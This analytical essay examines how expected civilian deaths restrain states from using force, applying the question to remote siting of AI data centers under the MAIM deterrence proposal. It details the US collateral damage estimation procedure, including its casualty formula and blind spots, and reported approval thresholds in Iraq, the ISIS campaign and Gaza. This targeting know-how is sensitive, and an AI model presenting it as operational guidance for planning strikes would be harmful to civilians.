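# Expected civilian casualties as a restraint on state use of force

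## How expected civilian deaths can hold a state back

Governments and armed forces sometimes cancel, delay or change an attack because they expect it to kill civilians. Lawyers, political scientists and military planners have studied this restraint mostly in bombing campaigns and drone strikes. Since 2025 it has also mattered in the debate over where to build the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

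In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) advise placing large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one "would not put cities into the crossfire". The trade publication DatacenterDynamics took this as a way to minimize collateral damage. Remote siting could reduce the number of people killed in each attack, but it could also make an attack more likely, because leaders may be more willing to strike a target with few people near it. A leader who would not fire at a building in a crowded suburb might fire at the same building in a desert, where the only people in range are a night shift of technicians.

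The paper draws an analogy with the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large cities. The Intercept (2026) made the same comparison and recalled that the American silo fields in the Upper Midwest, which would draw Soviet warheads away from population centers and toward farmland, were nicknamed the "nuclear sponge". The thin population around the silos limited how many people an attack would kill, but the threat of nuclear retaliation was supposed to discourage the attack. The silos are therefore weak evidence about whether empty surroundings invite a strike.

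The advice to site data centers remotely belongs to a larger proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The sabotage they describe escalates from espionage to covert tampering (an insider corrupts training data, or hackers quietly spoil a training run), then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then to kinetic strikes (attacks with bombs, missiles or drones), and finally to wider hostilities. They argue that a state cannot easily protect its data centers, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground one from hypersonic missiles, and burying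 one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. They add that kinetic attacks "are likely unnecessary", so remote siting is a precaution against strikes they hope no state will carry out.

States have since bombed data centers, though not for the reason MAIM supposes. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones on March 1, 2026, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Connor Martin described these attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* and expected them to have minimal effect on the global AI race. Hall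 (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, called attacks on data centers a new front in war. None of these attacks shows how a leader would respond to a rival's bid for dominance.

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas because energy is cheaper there. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that where data centers are built in peacetime may determine the risks civilians face once a war begins.

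### Expected, actual and deliberate deaths

Expected civilian deaths are the number of civilians a planner or leader thinks an attack will kill. Only this number can hold an attack back, because leaders decide whether to attack before anyone dies. It can be badly wrong. Planners may expect a strike to kill nobody and hit a house where three families are sheltering, or expect it to kill dozens and hit an empty building. Actual deaths matter later, when they anger people or lead planners to distrust their estimates, and so change what leaders expect of the next attack. Armed forces estimate the number through a step-by-step procedure called collateral damage estimation.

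The law of war also focuses on the harm expected before an attack. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to assess expected harm in good faith using the information they have at the time. The death toll alone does not show whether a commander broke the law.

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or civilian property from an attack on a military target. The prospect of it restrains only attackers who would rather the civilians lived, or who at least expect to face consequences for killing them. States have at times killed civilians deliberately, believing that terror would force an early surrender. For a government with that aim, a high expected death toll is a reason to strike, and a data center in the middle of a city would be a better target than one in the desert.

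Some of the expected deaths may come long after the explosion. Indirect harm means deaths and suffering that follow from the loss of services such as power, hospitals, banking or communications. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) gives the example of an attack on a power station that stops water purification and so spreads disease. An attack on a data center can cause indirect harm in a similar way, even if the people who depend on it live hundreds of miles away.

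### The routes of restraint

An estimate of civilian deaths restrains a state only if something makes its leader care about it. The most formal restraints are law and military rules. Under the law of war, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm, including deaths, injuries and property damage, is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker who sees that an attack will break this rule must cancel or suspend it.

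States wrote the proportionality rule into a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude from state practice that the rule is also part of customary law in both international and civil wars, so it binds states outside the treaty. That matters for data centers because the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol.

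There is no numerical threshold at which harm becomes excessive. Gillard calls excessiveness "a wide but not indeterminate standard" and says an attacker should apply it by first asking what harm the attack would cause and whether a reasonable person in the same position would foresee it. The attacker then weighs each harm, giving less weight to unlikely ones. The military advantage is weighed the same way, so a valuable target counts for less if the attack will probably miss it. Indirect harm counts however many steps separate it from the attack, provided the attack causes it and the attacker could foresee it.

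Only some of the gains a leader may want from a strike count as a military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, excludes gains that are purely political, economic or psychological. *The Principle of Proportionality*, an ICRC paper, also excludes benefits that are speculative or would appear only in the long term. A strike meant to stop a rival from dominating the world economy ten years from now would be hard to justify under this test, however important it was to the leader who ordered it.

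Proportionality also applies only if the target is lawful. According to Just Security, an attacker must first show that the data center makes an effective contribution to military action and that hitting it offers a definite military advantage. If it serves only civilians, the law forbids the strike even when nobody is inside. A remote location does not change that, but it can remove the proportionality objection to striking a data center that an army uses.

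Armed forces often set tighter limits on themselves than the law does. Gillard notes that NATO's governing council set an allowance of zero civilian casualties for its air campaign in Libya. Other rules permit a strike but require higher-level approval if the estimated civilian casualties exceed a set number.

Some leaders presumably refuse attacks because they think it wrong to kill bystanders. But they also answer to lawyers, voters and allies, and outsiders seldom know whether conscience or one of these pressures decided the matter. In 2023 Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, called the protection of civilians "both a moral necessity and a strategic imperative". Official statements like this mix moral and strategic motives and are weak evidence for either.

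Public opinion is a third route. It depends on casualty aversion, meaning that support for using force falls as the number of people killed rises, in this case foreign civilians. In *The Unintended Consequences of Restrictive Targeting Regimes*, Neugroschel attributes strict targeting rules to fear of alienating audiences at home, damaging foreign relations and being rebuked in the media. Surveys have measured the loss of domestic support in some detail. Neugroschel criticizes the rules, arguing that they can put civilians in more danger. They could do so by giving defenders a reason to keep military assets among civilians, whose presence would prevent strikes.

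Parties to a conflict are legally required to take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, and Just Security applies this duty to the military use of commercial data centers. So even if a city did shield AI compute (chips and the data centers that house them) from attack, a government would find it hard to justify using the city for that purpose.

Allies can restrain a state because they can withhold bases, overflight rights, intelligence or a vote. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes senior air planners who take great care over the law of war partly to win acceptance at home and partly "to maintain the international unity of effort".

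Finally, a state may hold back because it fears making new enemies. In a counterinsurgency, an army needs local people to tell it where the fighters are, and a strike that kills a family can turn the neighbors into informants or recruits for the insurgents. A state that bombs a rival's data center doesn't need local support, but it has an equivalent fear that civilian deaths will enrage the rival's public, which will then push its government to retaliate harder than it otherwise would. Between nuclear powers, this fear may matter more than the other restraints.

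### A rule for the decision

A simple inequality helps to keep these pieces apart. It is an accounting device: nobody has fitted it to data, and it does not assume that leaders do sums. A leader strikes when

pB > C + kD

Here p is the chance that the strike succeeds and B is the benefit if it does, so pB is the expected benefit. C covers every drawback other than civilian deaths, including the attacker's own losses and any retaliation that would come regardless of the death toll. D is the expected number of civilian deaths, and k is the weight the leader puts on each one. All five routes affect k, so even a leader with no scruples may have a high k if voters or allies punish the killing of civilians.

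Suppose moving the data center lowers expected deaths from D to D'. The move changes the leader's decision only if the leader would not strike the data center at the old site but would strike it at the new one.

1. The leader holds back at the old site when pB is no greater than C + kD. Taking C from both sides gives pB − C ≤ kD.
2. The leader strikes at the new site when pB > C + kD'. Taking C from both sides gives pB − C > kD'.
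3. Both hold together only when kD' < pB − C ≤ kD.

pB − C is the strike's value to the leader, leaving aside civilian deaths. Remote siting changes the leader's decision from holding back to attacking only when this value lies between kD' and kD. This range is k(D − D') wide, so it grows with the number of people the move takes out of danger and with how much the leader cares about each of them.

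In a hypothetical example, the city site puts 200 civilians at risk of death and the remote site puts 10. If everything is measured in units that make k equal to 1, the gap runs from 10 to 200.

| Leader | pB | C | pB − C | City site (kD = 200) | Remote site (kD' = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained by the deaths | 240 | 150 | 90 | No strike | Strike |
| Deterred by other costs | 240 | 400 | −160 | No strike | No strike |
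| Set on the benefit | 480 | 150 | 330 | Strike | Strike |

The result depends heavily on k, the weight a leader gives each civilian death. If the first leader cared a tenth as much about each death, the site would change the decision only for targets worth between 1 and 20, so the leader would strike a target worth 90 at either site. Anyone who thinks leaders give little weight to foreign civilian deaths should therefore expect that placing targets in remote areas would save lives in an attack and do little to make one more likely.

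This simple model gives the hundredth death the same weight as the first, whereas military approval rules change at set thresholds. It also holds p, B and C constant while D changes, though a remote site might be easier or harder to hit. B includes anything the leader values, even political gains that the law of proportionality excludes, so a strike can pass this test and still be illegal.

Where a data center is built doesn't affect its safety if other consequences are already enough to deter an attack. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute article, expect most American and Chinese data centers to be on home soil, which gives them some protection "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". An attack on the territory of a nuclear power risks a war, and that risk is part of C whether the building is in Nevada or northern Virginia. If that risk is enough to stop the attacker,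 the building doesn't depend on nearby civilians for protection, and moving it away from them makes it no less safe. In a very close case, the few deaths still expected at the remote site can also be enough to deter the attack, so the move again makes no difference.

A data center's location also does not affect whether a state attacks it if the benefit would outweigh the expected deaths even at a city site. This case is relevant to MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who contemplate bombing data centers because they see a graver danger in letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. For such a leader, the benefit is close to the value of national survival, and a few hundred or even a few thousand deaths in a foreign suburb would not change the decision. A remote site would only reduce the number of people killed.

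## How armed forces estimate civilian deaths before a strike

In the inequality above, D is the number of civilian deaths a leader expects from an attack. American commanders get a figure close to D from collateral damage estimation (CDE), which trained analysts carry out before a strike. Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction CJCSI 3160.01, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, sets the rules. The Pentagon wrote the 2009 version and the 2015 revision for limited circulation, but outsiders can read both. The revision drew on lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Versions C and D came later and are not fully public, so current practice may differ in places.

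The figure only approximates D, because it covers the wounded as well as the dead. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the procedure, gives the central question as how many civilians would be "injured or killed". An estimate of ten casualties might mean three deaths and seven injuries, and the procedure has no step for separating them.

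### The no-strike list

Work on the estimate begins before anyone picks a target. Each regional command of the US military keeps a no-strike list of places its forces may not attack, and intelligence agencies record each place's function, coordinates and outline in a shared database. The most sensitive category includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and prisons, as well as dams and chemical plants whose destruction could flood or poison people nearby. A less sensitive category includes homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, power and water utilities, banks and food stores.

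A protected place, such as a school, becomes a lawful target if fighters store weapons in it, and the regional commander can then take it off the list of protected places. Commanders may skip this step when the need to strike is urgent or when troops are taking fire from the building. Places that serve both soldiers and civilians are "dual-use", and the rules for each operation determine whether forces may attack them.

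Computer networks, including data storage sites, are not automatically on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat them as potential entries, depending on whether they support a protected function such as a hospital or a water system. The case for putting a data center that only trains AI models on the core list would be weak.

The list also depends on the quality of the mapping behind it. When commanders have no target list or area of interest to guide the work, the agencies map the national capital first, then other cities from largest to smallest, and places with fewer than 20,000 people last. Remote areas may therefore be the least thoroughly mapped.

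A lawful target can still be attacked if it stands next to a building on the no-strike list, such as a clinic. The clinic then becomes a "collateral object", which the attackers must try to spare, and they include it in the estimate.

### Five questions and five levels

The procedure comes down to five questions, which analysts and commanders must answer before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
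2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

The last question contains the proportionality rule, so the estimate informs the legal judgment but does not settle it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders that other considerations, including the mission and the risk to their own troops, may outweigh the estimate. They also say that nobody should use the procedure as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. The procedure therefore restrains commanders less than its length of well over a hundred pages might suggest.

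Analysts work through the questions at up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a zone around the target, called the collateral hazard area, and look for civilians or protected places inside it. The size of the zone depends on the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon could do more than an acceptable amount of harm. The radius allows for the weapon landing off its mark and for errors in the target's recorded position. If the zone is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analysts can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and they go up a level, where tighter restrictions on the attack usually make the zone smaller.

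Level 1 has the widest zone, big enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory, and involves the most checking. Analysts confirm that someone has identified the target and that the rules of the operation allow an attack. They check whether civilians also use the place and whether hitting it could release a toxic plume, start an uncontrollable fire or cause a flood. They then search images of the area, normally no more than 90 days old, and may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof.

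At Level 2 analysts narrow the zone by assuming that the attackers will use only guided weapons, and at Level 3 they narrow it again by specifying which weapon. At Level 4 they assume that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection, and assess whether the blast would damage the buildings around them. Level 5 is for cases in which the attackers cannot clear the zone by any of these means, and it is the only level at which analysts calculate a number of casualties.

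A strike that passes at one of the first four levels still carries some risk. For Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where a person standing unprotected in the open, in a summer-weight uniform, has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. For Level 4, it ends where the expected structural damage from blast falls below 1 percent. A Joint Staff chart in the 2009 briefing nevertheless marks casualties as "no" for Levels 1 to 4 and "yes" only for Level 5, so the commander's working figure for a strike that passes at Level 1 is zero casualties.

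Some targets, including dual-use buildings, go to Level 5 whatever surrounds them. Analysts count everyone inside a dual-use building as a civilian unless they have better information. If an army rented space in a commercial data center, for example, the estimate would include the center's night shift.

### The casualty estimate

At Level 5, analysts apply one formula to each building or open space that the weapon's effects could reach:

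casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Analysts calculate the affected area by multiplying the building's length, width and number of floors by the fraction of the building within the radius. They estimate the number of people using a table of population densities for the region, produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. The table has separate rows for homes, schools, restaurants, offices, factories, stadiums and other kinds of place, and separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

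The casualty factor, which is either 1 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected area whom analysts assume the strike will hurt or kill. For a building near the target, the factor is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. For a dual-use target, it is always 1. Analysts add up the results for all the buildings, then add any human shields the enemy has forced or tricked into being there and the casualties that specialists predict from plumes or floods. They round the total up to a whole number.

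A three-story office building 100 feet long and 60 feet wide has 18,000 square feet of floor space. The density table in the released instruction is blank, so this example uses invented densities of 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.2 by night. The estimate would be 72 people in the building during the day and between three and four at night.

Suppose the office stands beside the target and the outer half of the radius covers half of the office, or 9,000 square feet. The estimate is 9 × 4 × 0.25 = 9 casualties by day and 9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, which rounds up to 1, by night. Other positions give very different results.

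| Position of the office building | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the target, in the outer half of the radius only | 9,000 | 0.25 | 9 | 1 |
| Beside the target, partly in the inner half | 9,000 | 1 | 36 | 2 |
| The target itself, as a dual-use building | 18,000 | 1 | 72 | 4 |

Time of day affects the estimate more than any other factor in this example. If the daytime estimate exceeds the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number above which a strike needs higher approval, and the nighttime estimate does not, analysts mark the target for attack at night only. This restriction may save dozens of people, but it only delays the strike by a few hours.

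The factor can also change abruptly at half the radius. If a building's nearest corner is just outside that distance, its estimated casualties are a quarter of what they would be if the corner were just within it, though a few feet make little difference to the danger to the people inside.

The weakest input is the population density. If 40 people from a bombed neighborhood move into an office and sleep there, the density table still puts fewer than four people in it at night, so the estimate for a strike on that building is 4 when it should be 40. Analysts can replace the table with "pattern of life" data, which are surveillance records of when people come and go. This corrects the error if the surveillance detects the newcomers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

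### What the estimate leaves out

Under the instruction, analysts don't count civilians in transit whose presence they cannot predict, such as "cars passing on roads, people walking down the street". They are supposed to include gatherings they can foresee, such as a parade or rush-hour traffic. They assume that weapons work as designed, and they leave out secondary explosions because they cannot consistently predict them.

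The estimate also leaves out mistaken identification. Positive identification is the first of the five questions, and without it the analysts must stop. But identifying the target is mainly other people's job, and the analysts treat the result as certain. The formula has no term for the chance that a supposed headquarters is a family home. This is a large gap, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote to the five questions that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

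Casualty estimates include some indirect deaths but omit those caused by the loss of a service. Specialist agencies estimate casualties from chemical plumes, radiation and floods, and analysts add these to the total. Power lines that carry electricity to civilians count as protected objects, but if attackers cannot avoid damaging one and nothing else is at risk, the result is still "low". Nobody has to estimate how many patients will die when a hospital supplied by that line loses power. For a dual-use building, analysts count the civilians inside but not those who depend on it. According to Gillard, proportionality covers such deaths when an attacker could foresee them, so a commander who relies on the casualty estimate alone would weigh too little harm.

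The procedure also does not apply to cyberattacks. In 2015 the US military had no joint method for estimating their side effects, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of "cascading" harm where soldiers and civilians share a network. They noted that the number of links between systems may matter more than a thousand miles of physical distance. The number of people living near a data center would therefore be a poor guide to the harm from sabotaging it with software.

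The standard distances assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. Analysts who rely on the standard tables could therefore draw the zone too small around a building on a desert plain, though few people would usually be in the area they left out.

Other choices raise the estimate. The engineers who compile the distance tables round the figures up and assume the least accurate guidance system available for each guided warhead. When the neighboring buildings differ greatly in construction, analysts may base the zone on the weakest one. The procedure is much more cautious about the effects of explosives than about who is present.

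The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) sets out the European Union's method. It is based partly on NATO's 2011 method and has nearly the same five levels and exclusions for passers-by and malfunctioning weapons. Its rules for identifying targets are stricter, requiring at least two different means of identification unless a person keeps the target under permanent observation. Each contributing country also appoints a "red card holder", who can stop its own forces from taking part in a strike. Indirect harm requires a separate analysis because the method covers "primary weapon effects only".

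### Estimates against outcomes

In December 2021 The New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan (reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). The newspaper had used records requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. There were at least 2,866 such assessments in total. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents the military had judged credible and about three dozen others it had dismissed or not yet assessed.

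Most strikes did not go through the full procedure. For "deliberate" strikes, which planners prepared in advance, analysts generally produced a computer estimate from the pattern of life, the population density, the weapon and the type of building. But the overwhelming majority of strikes were "dynamic", meaning that crews found the target and attacked it within minutes or hours. In urgent cases, they were more likely to rely on an impromptu look at a video feed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow such hurried estimates, often a verbal call from an aircrew or a soldier on the ground, and describe them as a "degraded mode" of collateral damage estimation.

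One of the records is a chat log from a strike in East Mosul in January 2017. The crew typed in the number of men, women and children they could see at a building they believed ISIS held, and got clearance to fire. After the building collapsed, someone noticed what looked like children getting into a van. Khan later found that the building was an abandoned school where three families had been sheltering, and that ISIS had ordered at least one of the families to move there.

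The civilian deaths had several causes, some of which match the instruction's exclusions. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. Analysts leave such passers-by out of their estimates. Officials described these deaths as awful but inescapable. Khan's reporting suggests that crews could have avoided many of them by widening the camera's field of view or sending another drone, though surveillance aircraft were scarce.

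In other cases, analysts reported "no civilian presence" when families were already inside, sleeping through the day during the Ramadan fast or crowded into a single house for safety. Aerial video does not show people under a roof, and crews sometimes had only a few seconds of footage. Analysts also missed or failed to mention some civilians who were visible on the video.

The deadliest errors in the investigation came from misidentifying targets. In July 2016, American special forces bombed what they thought were ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. The bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering from the fighting, killing more than 120 of them. In Kabul in August 2021, a drone strike on a car that officials said was full of explosives killed ten members of one family.

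These records can't be used to work out how often estimates fail, because they begin with complaints. They leave out strikes that nobody reported, including those that killed no civilians and those whose civilian deaths the military never heard about. A better method starts from the strikes, as Khan and a sociologist had done earlier by investigating 103 airstrikes in part of northern Iraq. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they found that one strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That implies an official rate of about one strike in 155. The sample covers one area of one war and doesn't include what planners had predicted for each strike, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling.

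Independent counts also suggest that militaries underestimate civilian casualties. Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022) says the Pentagon reported 21 civilian deaths in Syria in 2019, while outside assessments ranged from 490 to 1,118. For Afghanistan in the same year, Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, gives an official count of 108 casualties and an outside count of 559. The outside figures are also uncertain, as the range for Syria shows. All these counts were made after strikes, so they are only indirect evidence about the estimates made beforehand. They matter because a military that misses most of the deaths afterwards has little chance of learning that its predictions were too low.

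*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), which Congress required the Pentagon to commission from the research organization RAND, is the most thorough official assessment of the system, though it deals mostly with what happens after a strike. It found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, that military records can be incomplete, and that intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy and have few resources left to work out where civilians are. The last finding is directly relevant to the density figure in the formula.

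Poor records make it hard to check predictions of civilian deaths. RAND's commentary *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) quotes an American officer as saying, "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much". Commands kept figures on separate spreadsheets, and one official had to fly to another country to watch the video of a strike.

A proper test of the estimates would compare them with deaths counted on the ground for a random sample of strikes. Neither Khan's investigation nor the RAND review did this. Outsiders cannot easily do it because the density values in the released instruction are blank and, in the East Mosul log, the military blacked out the number of people the crew saw.

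### Whether the formula is to blame

Defenders of the procedure can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the formula works, because a density table cannot protect villagers whose house analysts have mistaken for a barracks. The footnote in the 2015 instruction supports this view, as does a second RAND study, on the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (Military Times, 2022) reports that RAND attributed the casualties there mainly to conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, and found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies. Khan, a critic of the system, agrees that American bombs nearly always hit their intended targets. The military's spokesman told the newspaper that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world" because information is incomplete or misread.

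The defense is persuasive about the arithmetic but less so about passers-by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most incidents to misidentification, whereas in more than half of Khan's credible cases people entered the area too late for the crew to stop. The two findings cover different periods, and the military may have classified some cases differently. Either way, planners knew that people walk into target areas, yet they chose a method that counts passers-by only if someone can predict their arrival. An estimate for a strike beside a road should not start from zero.

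Even where misidentification is the whole explanation, it matters for restraint, because a leader needs to know how many people will die and not only how many would die if the intelligence were right. Let E be the formula's estimate, m the chance that planners have the wrong target, and W the number of civilians who would die in that case. The expected toll is then

(1 − m)E + mW

In an invented example, planners estimate that a strike will kill 1 civilian, but there is a 5 percent chance that they are wrong and it would kill 30 civilians in the building. The expected number of deaths is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 30) = 2.45. A small chance of a bad mistake can therefore more than double a low estimate, but it would barely change a high one. With an estimate of 60, the same calculation gives 58.5.

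To make this correction, planners would have to know how often identification fails in strikes of a given kind, but the Pentagon was not tracking this. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND review, found that the department was "not organized to monitor and analyze" trends in civilian casualties. In 2018 a researcher on an official study tried to analyze the casualty assessments as a group, and told the Times that almost all of the findings had disappeared from the final report.

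### How far to trust a low estimate

A low estimate is most reliable when the target is a fixed building, planners have identified it from several sources and watched it for weeks, and the people inside keep regular hours. The formula then has good inputs, and its cautious assumptions about weapons leave some margin for error. A large data center at a known address would meet several of these conditions, although overhead video cannot show who is using its computers. Planning time alone is not enough, since Khan found that strikes planned well in advance also frequently killed civilians.

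An estimate of civilian deaths is least trustworthy when the strike is hurried, when people in the area have fled their homes, or when the only evidence that a building is empty is a short video. Wars between major powers could produce many such strikes. RAND's reviewers found in 2022 that American commands planning for war against a near-equal opponent were unprepared for civilian harm, and that neither the European nor the Indo-Pacific command had staff dedicated to the issue.

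Lawrence Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, told Khan that the military uses its precise weapons to "make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before". If the estimates behind those attacks are too low, commanders will approve some that they would have refused had they known the likely toll. An estimate of zero should be read as a few deaths at most if the intelligence is right, with a small chance of dozens if it is wrong. It does not include any later deaths from lost power or medical care.

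## The limits that decide who may approve a strike

For years, the United States used a limit on expected civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), to decide who had to approve a strike. According to Defense Daily, a strike expected to exceed the NCV needed approval from the head of the air operations center, the general in charge of the regional command, the defense secretary or the president, depending on the operation.

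The NCV determines who may approve a strike, but it is not a legal maximum for civilian deaths. Under an NCV of ten, a strike expected to kill three civilians can still break the proportionality rule if the target has almost no military value. If the target is important enough, a strike expected to kill forty may be lawful, but someone more senior has to approve it.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, a target whose estimated civilian casualties exceed the NCV gets the label "CDE 5-High", which makes it a "sensitive" target. The procedure the Joint Staff described in 2009 allows only the president or the defense secretary to approve a strike on a sensitive target, but generals granted exceptions in later campaigns.

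A target can also be sensitive when nobody is expected to die, for instance because the strike could have serious political consequences or because the weapon's effects would cross a border. Some attacks are never checked against the casualty limit, because the Joint Chiefs require no estimate for tank guns, or for aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimeters. The law of war still applies to these attacks.

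### How the number began

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the Predator drone cell for the air campaign in Afghanistan, traces the NCV to the first day of that war. On October 7, 2001, a Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving a house in Kandahar and getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten told Defense Daily that the staff knew the four were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said the staff couldn't prove it and refused permission to fire. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

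A few months later Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten imagines a general using one: "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." On this account, the number began as a way to let commanders fire without arguing with lawyers. This is one officer's recollection, and Gersten dislikes the NCV, so the account may be slightly oversimplified, but it fits how the limit worked later.

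### The values by campaign

Armed forces rarely publish these limits, and most of the known figures come from officers who spoke to reporters. Gersten is the main source on the American campaigns. Michael Gordon reported the approval limits for Iraq in The New York Times in July 2003, and Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported the Israeli limits in the same newspaper in December 2024.

| Campaign | Reported limit | Above the limit |
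|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | No standing number, on Gersten's account | NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets one at a time |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | Varied with the target; no single published value | Central Command or Washington |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | The defense secretary decided; more than 50 requests, none refused |
| Islamic State, 2014–2016 | 0 for most targets | Central Command granted each of Gersten's requests |
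| Gaza, from October 2023 | Up to 20 for each strike | Senior commanders decided, sometimes accepting more than 100 |

The Kosovo entry is based on Gersten's remark that before September 2001 a casualty limit "wasn't per se discussed", because officers treated proportionality as a matter of judgment. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, American aircraft in Afghanistan followed American rules, while allied aircraft followed other rules. Whether a strike could go ahead might therefore depend on which country's aircraft was overhead.

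In Iraq, commanders sent the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, more than 50 proposed strikes that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians each, and he approved them all. The threshold of 30 was therefore not a ceiling, but it may still have restrained commanders in two ways that the refusal rate doesn't measure. Officers don't usually submit requests they expect to be refused, and a planner with an estimate of 35 could get below 30 without asking anyone by choosing a smaller bomb or a later hour.

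In the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), the limit was far lower. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes the standard, "NCV = 0", from the military's report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that had violated it. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the campaign, said that when an urgent strike needed a higher limit, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, with a phone call and ask for an NCV of 15. "100 times out of 100", Austin told him to do what he saw best. When a strike was less urgent, discussion could take hours, which gave the staff time to find a safer method but also gave the target time to move.

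Outside declared war zones, the Obama administration's guidance required "near certainty that non-combatants will not be injured or killed" instead of setting a numerical limit, according to a summary by Northern Public Radio (2016). This standard is close to an NCV of zero, though it leaves open how sure "near certainty" is.

The limits in the ISIS campaign loosened at the end of 2016. In March 2017, during the battle for Mosul, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the same building, and more than 100 civilians died. Clouds had blocked video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. No NCV could have prevented the strike, because the general had no even roughly accurate estimate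 of civilian deaths to compare with it.

### The reported limits in Gaza

Kingsley and colleagues drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. They reported that on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli high command authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, including strikes on low-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often been able to approve a strike only if they concluded that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The most senior officers also approved a handful of attacks on Hamas leaders despite expecting each one to put more than 100 civilians in danger. In November 2023, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

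Yuval Abraham had reported similar figures in +972 Magazine in April 2024: 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter and more than 100 for a senior commander. Both accounts rely on anonymous officers, but they agree closely and come from different newsrooms.

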